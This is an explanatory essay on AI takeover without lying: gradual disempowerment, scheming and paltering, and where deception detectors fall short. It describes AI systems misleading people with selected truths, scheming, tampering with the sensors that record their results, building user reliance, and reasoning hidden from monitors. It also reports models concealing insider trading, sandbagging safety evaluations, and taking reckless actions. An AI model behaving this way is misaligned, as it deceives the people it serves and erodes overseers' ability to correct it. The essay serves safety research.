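# Safety priorities if misaligned AI can gain power without ever lying

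## What it means to gain power without lying

A misaligned AI is a system whose behaviour serves goals that the people affected by it would not endorse. Such a system could gain power without lying, because people openly hand authority to machines that do their jobs well. Researchers have usually pictured a misaligned system as hiding its goals, behaving well while people watch and acting once nobody can stop it. A good deal of safety work has therefore gone into building detectors for hidden goals, but these may find nothing in a system that gains power openly.

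### A ministry and its procurement system

In a hypothetical case, a ministry of public works uses an AI system to rank bids for road repairs, school furniture and ambulances. The ministry publishes what the system optimises, which is the price paid relative to the official estimate and the share of contracts that suppliers complete on time without a lawsuit. For two years the system only makes recommendations, and a civil servant signs the contracts. Its recommendations reduce prices and disputes, and officials who overrule it usually regret doing so. The minister therefore lets it award small contracts by itself, and later all of them. In the fifth year the ministry asks it to redesign the procurement procedure, and it writes new tender templates, new standards for bidders and a data format that suppliers must build into their own software.

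Meanwhile, the published measure becomes a worse guide to what the public wants. Easy road jobs are the most likely to finish on time, so the templates come to favour patching over resurfacing. Contracts go to firms that depend on the ministry for business, because those firms do not sue it. The figures improve every year while the roads get worse. The system answers every question truthfully. It gives auditors a losing firm's score and the reasons for it, and if they ask whether it pursues anything besides the published measure, it correctly says no. By the time a new minister wants the old procedure back, the officials who ran it have retired, the procurement law refers to the system's scores, and no supplier can file a bid in the old format.

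Albania has come closest to trying this. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a digital avatar, as a minister overseeing public procurement (EU Institute for Security Studies, 2025). Rama said he planned for Diella to manage and award all public contracts, according to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025). In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he later described a more limited role, in which Diella supervises the drafting of specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids, while humans make the decisions. In the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gave autumn of the following year as the target for first using AI in procurement. Albania is therefore at most approaching the first year of the invented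 ministry.

### The basic terms

Deception means purposely causing someone to hold a false belief, by a lie or by a misleading truth. Researchers disagree about whether it has to be on purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves the term "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something, which excludes honest mistakes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require intention and counts any output that systematically produces false beliefs. If the ministry's cheerful annual figures leave voters wrongly thinking that the roads are improving, and the system didn't intend this, it has deceived them only by the broader definition.

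Concealment means keeping goals, abilities or actions from being noticed, whether or not anyone says anything false. Some definitions of deception include it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, counts a deliberate attempt to conceal facts as deception if the attempt serves to maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The two terms are better kept separate, because a tool can detect one and miss the other. Scheming means covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate. Deception detection means any method for finding lies, concealment or hidden goals in a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity.

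Delegation means giving a system the task of deciding or acting on someone's behalf, and delegated authority is the set of decisions and actions the system may take without further human approval. In the ministry, that set starts out empty because a human signs everything. But Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decision-making and notes that either can happen without the other. Officials who sign nearly every recommendation unread have already handed over trust, though they still hold every decision on paper. Handover is the deliberate transfer of society's most consequential decisions to AI, which Kokotajlo expects will eventually become a heated political topic.

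AI takeover is a state in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions, however they came to make them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise places takeover at the point where AI makes the most relevant decisions and humans can no longer interfere. The paper gives misalignment of the AI's goals a separate probability and notes that the bad outcome does not require an openly hostile AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales limits the term to AI systems "actively seizing power". The capture of one ministry is not a takeover under either definition. If AI captured a whole state in the same way, Bales would call the result human disempowerment by a route other than takeover. The broader definition suits the present question better because people would have lost the same thing either way.

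### Power seized or granted, intentions hidden or open

The standard story of misaligned AI involves concealment because people might otherwise intervene. If an AI system starts gathering power in unintended ways, people may well notice and stop it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the usual next step, which is that a system smarter than its overseers has an incentive to hide its true objective until they can no longer interfere. Both steps assume that the overseers would object if they knew, so the incentive to hide goes away where nobody would object.

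Two distinctions sort the possibilities. Power can be seized or granted, and the system's intentions can be hidden or open.

| | Intentions hidden | Intentions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Power seized** | A scheming system performs well, waits for its chance and takes control | A system too strong to resist takes control by force or threat and has no need of disguise |
| **Power granted** | A system convinces people that it is safe; they deploy it widely; it uses its position against them | Firms and governments give up decisions for the sake of efficiency, as the ministry did |

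Most deception research concerns the top left cell. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the paradigm schemer as an AI that performs well while it waits, hoping one day to escape and seize power. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this case harder to catch because the model can behave differently when it suspects one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) mentions both cells of the bottom row. In one, AI systems deceive people into deploying them widely. In the other, companies and governments gradually cede control for efficiency and competitiveness. This is close to what other writers call gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation.

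Open seizure is the odd cell because force looks like a poor strategy for a system without an overwhelming advantage. Carlsmith notes in a 2025 essay that much of the classic literature assumes a superintelligent system with so large an advantage that it need not worry about failing. Bales says that people would retaliate against a system that used force, perhaps by trying to shut it down, and would have other AI systems to help them, so a power-seeking system might do better by trading with humans than by fighting them. If Bales is right, some of the probability that people assign to the top row belongs in the bottom one, where the system gets what it needs by being useful and getting paid. Seizure also relies partly on earlier grants of power, since one reason Bales gives for taking it seriously is that people will already have handed a great deal of power to AI systems.

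Seized power is also hard to distinguish from granted power. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* warns that a lawful, peaceful takeover may still be involuntary, and imagines AI systems that bribe politicians into legalising ruinous pollution. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who does not disempower the players, because the coach runs their training with their consent and for their good. Power over people becomes domination when it is illegitimate, and one plausible sign of illegitimacy is that the holder could use the power against their interests. The ministry's system began as something like the coach. Officials consented to recommendations in the first year, but that hardly amounts to consent to everything the system controlled in the fifth.

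### Four situations in which nobody lies

"Without lying" covers at least four different situations, and the ministry's story could illustrate each with small changes. Suppose we had a perfect lie detector, which fires whenever a model says something it believes to be false, and a perfect goal detector, which fires whenever a model has an aim it has not disclosed. The lie detector would not fire in any of the four situations, and the goal detector would fire in at most two.

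In the story as told, the system follows a bad measure that anyone could have read on the ministry's website. It has no other aim for the goal detector to find.

In a different version, the system's aim is visible and people accept it. The system states in its redesign proposal that a few large suppliers will end up with most of the work, because that arrangement scores best, and parliament reads the proposal and votes for it. Again, neither detector flags anything. Sometimes people who accept an aim also endorse it, and then the system is not misaligned. But the people who vote are seldom all the people affected, and those who accept the aim because of early savings may reject it after ten years of bad roads.

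Misleading people with selected truths is a harder case. Here the annual report puts the savings on page one, mentions the road surveys in an appendix and describes patched surfaces as "maintained". In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) call this paltering, which means actively using truthful statements to give a misleading impression. They distinguish it from both lying and passively leaving things out. Requiring a model to be truthful does not prevent paltering, because, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) observes, a system able to produce only true statements could still mislead by cherry-picking facts.

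Current models can slant a summary of true facts without being told to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three true facts in favour of a decision and three against. Every model summarised the facts twice, once neutrally and once after learning an institution's goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The models hardly ever dropped facts. The largest shift in inclusion was 0.03, on a scale where leaving out a single unfavourable fact counts as 0.33. Their wording shifted much more. On a scale where each mention of a fact scores between −1 and 1, every model moved towards the institution's goal by 0.15 to 0.30. Every model also moved favourable facts nearer the front. Someone checking such a summary against the record would find almost every fact included. The scores describe the text and don't measure how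 much these shifts change a reader's decision.

Ordinary training may make paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, made paltering more frequent and more harmful. Tests for paltering are scarce. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks and found that all test for fabricated content, nine test for omission, and three touch on true but misleading statements.

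Lie detectors are not designed to catch misleading selections of true statements. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect responses asserting at least one statement the model believes is false. They do not aim to detect deceptive intent or misleading truths. If the ministry itself told the system to make the programme look good, a goal detector would tell the ministry nothing new, but a voter would learn something from it. There may also be no goal to detect. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and learned, under a training reward biased by nationality, to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. That could be a plan to get past the monitor or a reflex without awareness, and they consider it unclear whether a detector of strategic deception should flag it.

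In the last situation, the system would truthfully answer the question "Could the ministry still run a tender without you?", but nobody asks, so it makes no statement that could be a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues have a partial remedy. After each step of a model's work, they insert a question, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for, supply the answer themselves and read the model's internal reaction. A lie detector can then score some omissions. Someone still has to think of the right question, and that example would not expose the ministry's system, which did only what officials asked of it. A goal detector fires here if the system leaves an aim unsaid, but not if it leaves unsaid that the last official able to run a tender retired in the spring.

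### The question, put as a conditional

The main question is which safety work would lose, keep or gain value if a misaligned system did not need concealment to gain power. It is uncertain whether AI systems will gain power this way. The answer would take the form of a research portfolio, a division of money and researchers among lines of safety work. The right division depends partly on spillover, the value that research aimed at one scenario has in another.

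Research that is useful only for exposing schemers loses the most value, because even a perfect detector of hidden goals can remove only the risk that depends on them. Deception detection keeps more of its value than this suggests. The system in the example is truthful by assumption, but a real ministry would need something like a lie detector to learn whether the answers it was getting were honest. Work on giving AI systems better goals also keeps its value, because bad goals do damage in every cell of the table.

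Work that helps whether or not a system is hiding anything may deserve more effort. One example is outcome-based assessment, which judges a system by the measured results of its use, whatever its intentions. For the ministry, that means sending someone to drive the roads. How useful this check is depends on how independent it is of the figures the system already optimises.

Another measure is to limit delegated authority. The ministry could have capped the value of the contracts the system awards, or let only people write the rules. Carlsmith's 2025 essay distinguishes shaping an AI's motivations from shaping the options open to it. These limits shape its options, and they constrain an honest system as much as a scheming one.

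The third candidate is preserving human competence, which guards against deskilling. Deskilling happens when people lose a skill, or never learn it, because a machine does the task for them. For example, the ministry let its last officials who could judge a bid retire, even though it still needed them.

Skilled officials would not have been enough, however, because the law and the suppliers' software were both built around the system. Institutions therefore need reversal capacity, the practical ability to take a delegated decision back and carry it out acceptably. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues for it at the scale of a whole society. AI systems in charge might have reason to hand authority back, for example if they found that they could not stay trustworthy as they grew more capable. The essay considers this likely enough that people should not dismantle their own decision-making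 institutions in the meantime.

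## Theory: how power could pass to AI without deception

The ministry lost control of its roads without anyone lying. No whole society has lost control to AI in this way, so the argument that one could is theoretical. The most modest version is that machines will serve measurable goals better than the goals people actually care about, and the boldest is that people could permanently lose their influence over civilisation.

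### Goals that are easy to measure

Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". A police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, for example, but has no comparable way to train one to reduce unreported crime. Similarly, it is easier to train a system to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives, and easier to increase their wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

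At first, people notice when a measure stops tracking its purpose, and they improve the measure or forbid the worst tricks. As the systems grow more complex, the repairs become too hard for people to work out unaided, so people automate the repairs too and judge them by some other easy measure. Eventually, anyone who attempts a large correction faces millions of systems whose simple goals it would frustrate. The ministry began automating its repairs in the fifth year, when it asked the procurement system to rewrite the procurement procedure.

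It isn't obvious that such systems would stay honest. In the comments under the essay, Christiano said that developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable on video. Even after things had gone wrong, the videos would look fine, because the trouble would lie in facts too complicated for people to understand. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere described systems that tamper with the camera, which would be deception. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering involve intermediate stages that a weaker AI could detect and penalise, so he expected this protection to fail only late.

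If Christiano is right, AI gaining power without deception depends partly on people catching AI that does deceive. Without monitors for tampering, faking good results might be easier for systems trained to produce results that look good. Abandoning deception detection would therefore probably leave people with faked results as well as bad measures.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano described how much power people might hand over before anything goes wrong. In his scenario, AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most trades. Few people understand these fields any longer, so they judge the systems by results, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring. Christiano expects much of this in good futures too. His two routes to takeover do involve deception, with systems either corrupting the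 evidence that people use to reward them or scheming. But people have already given the systems power openly and for ordinary reasons. A lie detector might still catch the deception, though the warning would help only if people could still act on it.

### Which takeover stories need deception

Takeover stories differ mainly in three variables. One is speed, meaning whether AI abilities jump within a very short time or grow step by step. Another is whether a single system takes over or many do. The last is where the bad goals come from. Developers may have trained the systems on a faulty objective, which researchers call outer misalignment. Or the systems may have picked up a different objective during training, which they call inner misalignment. Whether a story needs deception is a further question:

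| Story | Speed | Systems | Misalignment | Need for deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system suddenly becomes superintelligent and takes control | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Only while people could still stop it |
| Automated organisations take over whole industries within months | Fast | Many | Outer | Some: they run news sites anonymously and select which true stories to publish |
| Systems pursue what is easy to measure | Slow | Many | Outer | None |
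| Systems take control of the sensors that record their results | Slow | Many | Outer | Yes |
| Automated firms produce more and more for one another | Slow | Many | Outer | None |
| Systems learn an unrelated goal, obey while they are weak and then seize power | Slow | Many | Inner | Yes, while they are weak |

Both of the stories that need no deception are slow, so each needs an explanation for why people don't change their minds over the years. The usual explanation is competition. When systems pursue easily measured goals, there are few visible disasters, so moderate competition may be enough to keep people going. Much fiercer competition is needed to keep them going through a long series of visible disasters. In general, the less a story relies on deception or sudden strength, the more pressure on people to continue it requires.

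### Firms that trade with one another

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario driven mainly by competition. Technology companies start selling software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading mostly with one another, because they negotiate faster than anyone else. Within a few years they need nothing from outside the group, and their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

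The public has little to complain about at this stage, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Harm is also hard to establish under antitrust law, because the test is whether consumers are worse off. Board members wonder whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

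Critch then varies the details to see whether the ending changes. In one variant, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or become less important, and governments find they could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war.

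All the variants end the same way. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to reach its result whichever person or machine carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Likewise, correcting or closing a single AI company might achieve little if its competitors took over its customers.

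Nobody in the slow variants needs to lie, although the companies become very hard to understand. They adopt digital currencies for speed, not to avoid scrutiny, but auditors lose track of them as a result. The ending is harder to believe than the beginning. Competition explains why firms automate, but they can make the planet uninhabitable only if their owners can't or won't stop them. In the terms used earlier, people grant the companies power, which the companies could then keep by force because their factories are well defended.

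### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to culture and the state. The first of its six claims is that economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this.

They next claim that people keep these institutions serving them through both explicit and implicit control. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have implicit control because institutions can't function without human labour and thought. For example, a government that lets its people starve soon has nobody to collect its taxes. Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. The US economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP,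 and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

The third claim is that both kinds of control weaken as AI replaces people. A strike is no threat to an employer who can run the factory without the strikers, and consumers without wages have less to spend. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to do what its citizens want.

Fourth, institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. The ministry's old officials could also have raised their completion rate by choosing easy jobs, but the system was better at it.

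The fifth claim is that failures spread from one institution to another. For example, voters might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and changing public opinion. The sixth is that if enough institutions drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. Even the cruellest past governments depended on people and tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic needs, but a government that relied on machines instead might not have that limit.

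Competition again explains why people would go along with this. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to make slower and worse decisions than companies that let AI decide, and perhaps to go out of business. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers that don't apply to machines. Few people will spend years learning a job they expect to be automated. For this reason alone, the ministry's last competent officials could retire without successors well before the system was good enough to replace them.

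The early claims are more convincing than the last one. It is plausible that a government depends on its taxpayers and that this dependence protects them. It is much less clear that explicit control would fail once implicit control had gone. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments pay attention to them. One could reply that pensioners live among workers, in states that still need workers. There is no precedent for what happens to voting rights in a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

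### A model of advice and reliance

The arguments so far are verbal, so it is hard to tell which assumptions their conclusions depend on. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives an exact model of a small part of the problem, in which one person has an AI adviser that can only talk. The adviser seems safe because the person can always ignore it.

The central variable is influence, written ε, which is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round the person does what the adviser recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Influence then changes according to this rule:

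next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. The factor 1 − ε is included because someone who already follows most of the advice can follow only a little more.

The adviser's reward is the person's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which has an η of zero, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second option lowers immediate approval by c but raises later approval, because people who rely on the adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly. Each unit of influence adds α to the approval in every round.

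Building reliance therefore means giving up some reward now for more later, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the adviser values later rewards. Let γ be the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Oberman proves that if γ is at most c / (αη + c(1 − δ)), the best policy is to always answer plainly. If γ is above that threshold and reliance doesn't fade, the best policy is to build reliance until influence reaches a certain level and answer plainly from then on. That level approaches complete influence as γ approaches 1.

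Oberman's numerical example sets c at 0.1, α at 1, η at 0.01 and δ at zero. The threshold for γ is then about 0.909, and the adviser's γ is 0.95, so it is patient enough to build reliance. Suppose, however, that the adviser's memory resets after each session. A reliance-building message in the first round loses the adviser 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later gains are worth about 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the loss, so the adviser never builds reliance. In a session of 16 rounds, the later gains are worth about 0.102, so it does.

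Without resets, the formulas imply that the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops when the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. In the example, the person values a hard task and the adviser keeps recommending an easy one, so the person loses about 47% of what they could have achieved alone.

None of this requires a false statement. A message can build reliance even while recommending what the person already planned to do, so someone who checks the advice message by message may find nothing wrong. Checking the person's reliance at launch doesn't help either, because the conversation later changes it. A cap on influence that the conversation can't loosen works better, since it limits how much control the person can lose from then on. But with γ at 0.95, Oberman's general bound on this loss is informative only for caps below 5%. Frequent memory resets remove the incentive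 to build reliance, but they don't limit how much influence the adviser could gain within a session. Neither measure reverses changes the adviser has already caused.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the person's goals never change, and the person either obeys advice or ignores it, though many people use good advice to form a better plan. Oberman assumes that approval rises with reliance but doesn't estimate by how much. The theorem that more influence leaves people with less guaranteed power also requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, which is realistic for a chatbot. But the model leaves out deskilling, so it may understate the damage. High influence isn't harmful in itself, and Oberman's measure of loss credits the adviser when it helps. The theorems also cover only a single relationship, and in a whole society the people who set the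 cap would be taking advice too.

### When delegation becomes permanent

Losing influence is worse if people can't get it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the route from delegation to permanent disempowerment into three steps. People transfer important authority to AI, their own ability to shape events erodes, and then they lose every realistic way of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may still have effective rights to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

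By this standard, the ministry's position is bad but recoverable. The new minister has the right to decide but nothing to replace the system with. But parliament can still change the procurement law, and the ministry could hire officials from a country that never automated. The loss would become permanent only if that help disappeared too. A worldwide process, such as the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, could have this effect even if each country's own loss were reversible.

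In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to go back. They would have no alternative to the systems they had come to depend on, and the systems would be able to stop them. By then, AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, and reversing the changes would go against their goals. The lack of an alternative could arise without any ill will. The ability to stop people matters only if the systems would use it, which depends on their goals.

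### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that well-aligned AI would warn its users. If AI systems did what their users intended, shareholders could ask whether the company's plans would leave them powerless. A capable and honest AI adviser would tell them if so and suggest another plan. Shareholders wouldn't need to be wise or public-spirited to ask, because powerful people generally want to stay powerful. Caution needn't slow the company down, since it could automate completely, trade as fast as its competitors and still spend the profits as its owners wished.

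But a warning is useful only to people who can act on it. A minister who learns that automation will make the ministry lose its independence still has to defend higher prices at the next election if the ministry doesn't automate. A race to automate also continues if only half the companies heed the warning. And many AI systems would work for institutions, whose instructions may differ from what any of their members want. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

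The objection succeeds if caution in practice sets a company back only once, but it is doubtful if caution slows the company's growth every year. Suppose a careful company loses a tenth of its size once and then grows as fast as a competitor that started at the same size. It will always be nine tenths as big as the competitor, and its owners will keep most of their influence. Now suppose instead that caution reduces its growth to 8% a year while the competitor grows at 10%. After about 38 years it will be half as big as the competitor, and it will keep falling further behind.

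In the discussion with Christiano, Shulman also doubted that a period of partial control would last long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage, whereas people who had lost the power to undo damage would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the period might look short from outside, perhaps about a year, but still considered it the important part of the story because it contains the last moments when people could act.

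Surely nobody would give power to a system that announced a plan to use up the oxygen. In Critch's story, however, the companies' visible aim is to produce more, and they supply cheap goods long before they cause harm. Their real objectives are enormous sets of numbers that nobody can interpret, so they are neither disclosed nor deliberately hidden. Tools that could read a model's goals would therefore be useful even if no system was trying to conceal anything, which is a reason not to write off all research on hidden goals.

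Another reply is that owners and voters could still coordinate. Shareholders and citizens would keep their votes, and AI systems would have none unless people gave them some. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies can use their profits to influence voters, and in Critch's account, stricter countries lose out when they act alone. These points suggest that coordination would be difficult, but they don't show that it would fail. If only the owners coordinated, a small group of people would probably become very powerful, but humans as a whole would not be disempowered. Most people might be no better off, but the remedies would then include constitutional limits and competition law at least as much as better AI.

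Finally, AI could gain power without making people worse off. Bales distinguishes power over other people from the power to do things. Discovering a cure for cancer would increase what both the discoverer and the patients can do. AI systems could likewise become extremely capable without reducing what people can do. Bales also separates the ability to build a good life from influence over the course of civilisation. If people ran a flourishing Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people could still build good lives but would lack most of the influence over civilisation's course. Kulveit and colleagues consider it a great loss if people no longer decide what the economy is for, even if they live comfortably. Whether that is right depends partly on values.

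Bales argues that the worst outcomes are most plausible if AI systems have long-term goals that demand vast resources. Systems with modest goals need only modest resources and have little reason to control civilisation. He adds that many modest systems together might have the same effect as one ambitious system, but sets this possibility aside. It is the main concern of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues, so his argument doesn't rule out their conclusion.

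These arguments show that people could lose power to AI without deception, and they identify conditions that would make this more or less likely, but they don't give a probability. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate one. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment speculative and leans towards scepticism about takeover. Christiano's median expectation in 2019 was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. Better estimates would require facts that theory can't supply, such as how quickly people come to rely on AI advice, how quickly that reliance fades, and how much business a company loses by keeping people in charge.

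## Experiments on deception detectors: what they catch and what they miss

Researchers can't yet test whether a society would hand power to honest machines, but they can test deception detectors and work out from each test's design how the detector would respond to a system that isn't hiding anything.

Deception detection tools depend on different kinds of evidence. Honesty tests and most classifiers that read a model's internal activity work only when the model makes a false statement. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only when the model writes its reasoning down, and audits for hidden objectives need a pattern of behaviour to discover. Honesty tests and most classifiers would therefore miss a misaligned system that gains power without lying, but reasoning monitors and audits may still detect it.

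### Honesty tests

An honesty test has to separate lying from being wrong, since a model that gives the wrong date for a battle may not know the right one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement. The researchers then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Another model converts each response into a definite value, and a program compares the values. The researchers count a statement as a lie if it contradicts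 the belief. They don't count evasive answers or answers from a model without a consistent belief.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten in their main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest. These models are old now, so the rates don't describe current systems. The method held up fairly well in two checks. Human labels agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers removed the pressure to lie and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time.

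The benchmark deliberately leaves out lies of omission. The ministry's truthful procurement system would therefore get a perfect score, as would most of the slanted summaries that Giannouris and colleagues collected.

The ministry's auditors could still use such a test to learn how far to trust the system's explanations when it had a reason to distort them. They would need another way to find out that the scoring rule was bad.

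### Probes that read internal activity

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and flags the response if the total passes a threshold. To train a probe, researchers collect activations from honest and dishonest answers and look for the weights that best separate the two.

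Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known probes of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. Some of their training examples contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and others came from simple role-play. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly in a safety evaluation. When they set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses caused a false alarm, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

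They still considered this too weak to be a robust defence. One reason for caution is that a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 honest answers a day on a service that gives a million of them.

Another reason is that a probe may have learned something other than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses by asking three models about basic facts, both as a helpful assistant and as someone who rejects those facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could sort these responses by detecting the role-play instruction, so the researchers also placed the true and false answers under the same instruction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to tell the true answers from the false ones.

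To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built tests that separated truth from things that usually go with it. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience rather than falsehood would flag the correct answer. In another test, earlier examples in the conversation made a false answer more likely than the true one. In the third, the model played a character who privately believed something false. All eight probes failed at least one test. A new probe, whose training included correct answers that break instructions, passed all three.

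A probe that confuses honesty with obedience could be seriously flawed where people grant power willingly. If a government told its AI system to mislead the public, the probe might pass the system because it was following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying broadly, as saying anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, whatever its intentions. But even this definition requires the model to say something false, which the procurement system never does.

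A model's internal activity can reveal more than whether it is lying. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. Such evidence is useful even if the model never says anything false, but it requires the model to represent the action as wrong. The procurement system might not represent its preference for patching as wrong.

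### Monitors that read written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can give this text to a second model, which reports anything that looks worrying.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, measures how much such a monitor can find out. In some tests, researchers change the model's situation in a way that affects its answer, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning that this happened. In others, it has to identify how the model reached its result or whether the result has a property such as harmfulness. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Most frontier models were monitorable, though not perfectly.

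*Monitoring Monitorability* points out that written reasoning can also expose a goal before the model acts on it. This makes the reasoning much more useful than a lie detector when nobody is lying. The procurement system might write that patching jobs finish on time more often than resurfacing jobs, so the new template should score patching higher. That would be honest, and an official who read it would learn why the roads were getting worse. But a monitor told to report sabotage would not flag it, because the system is doing what the ministry asked.

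The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gives monitors a wider task. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, which covers mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. A monitor with this task could catch the change in the templates if its instructions described the intended result as good roads and didn't just repeat the published measure.

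Models are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode without intervention. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) had found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over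 tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models do this unprompted in ordinary use.

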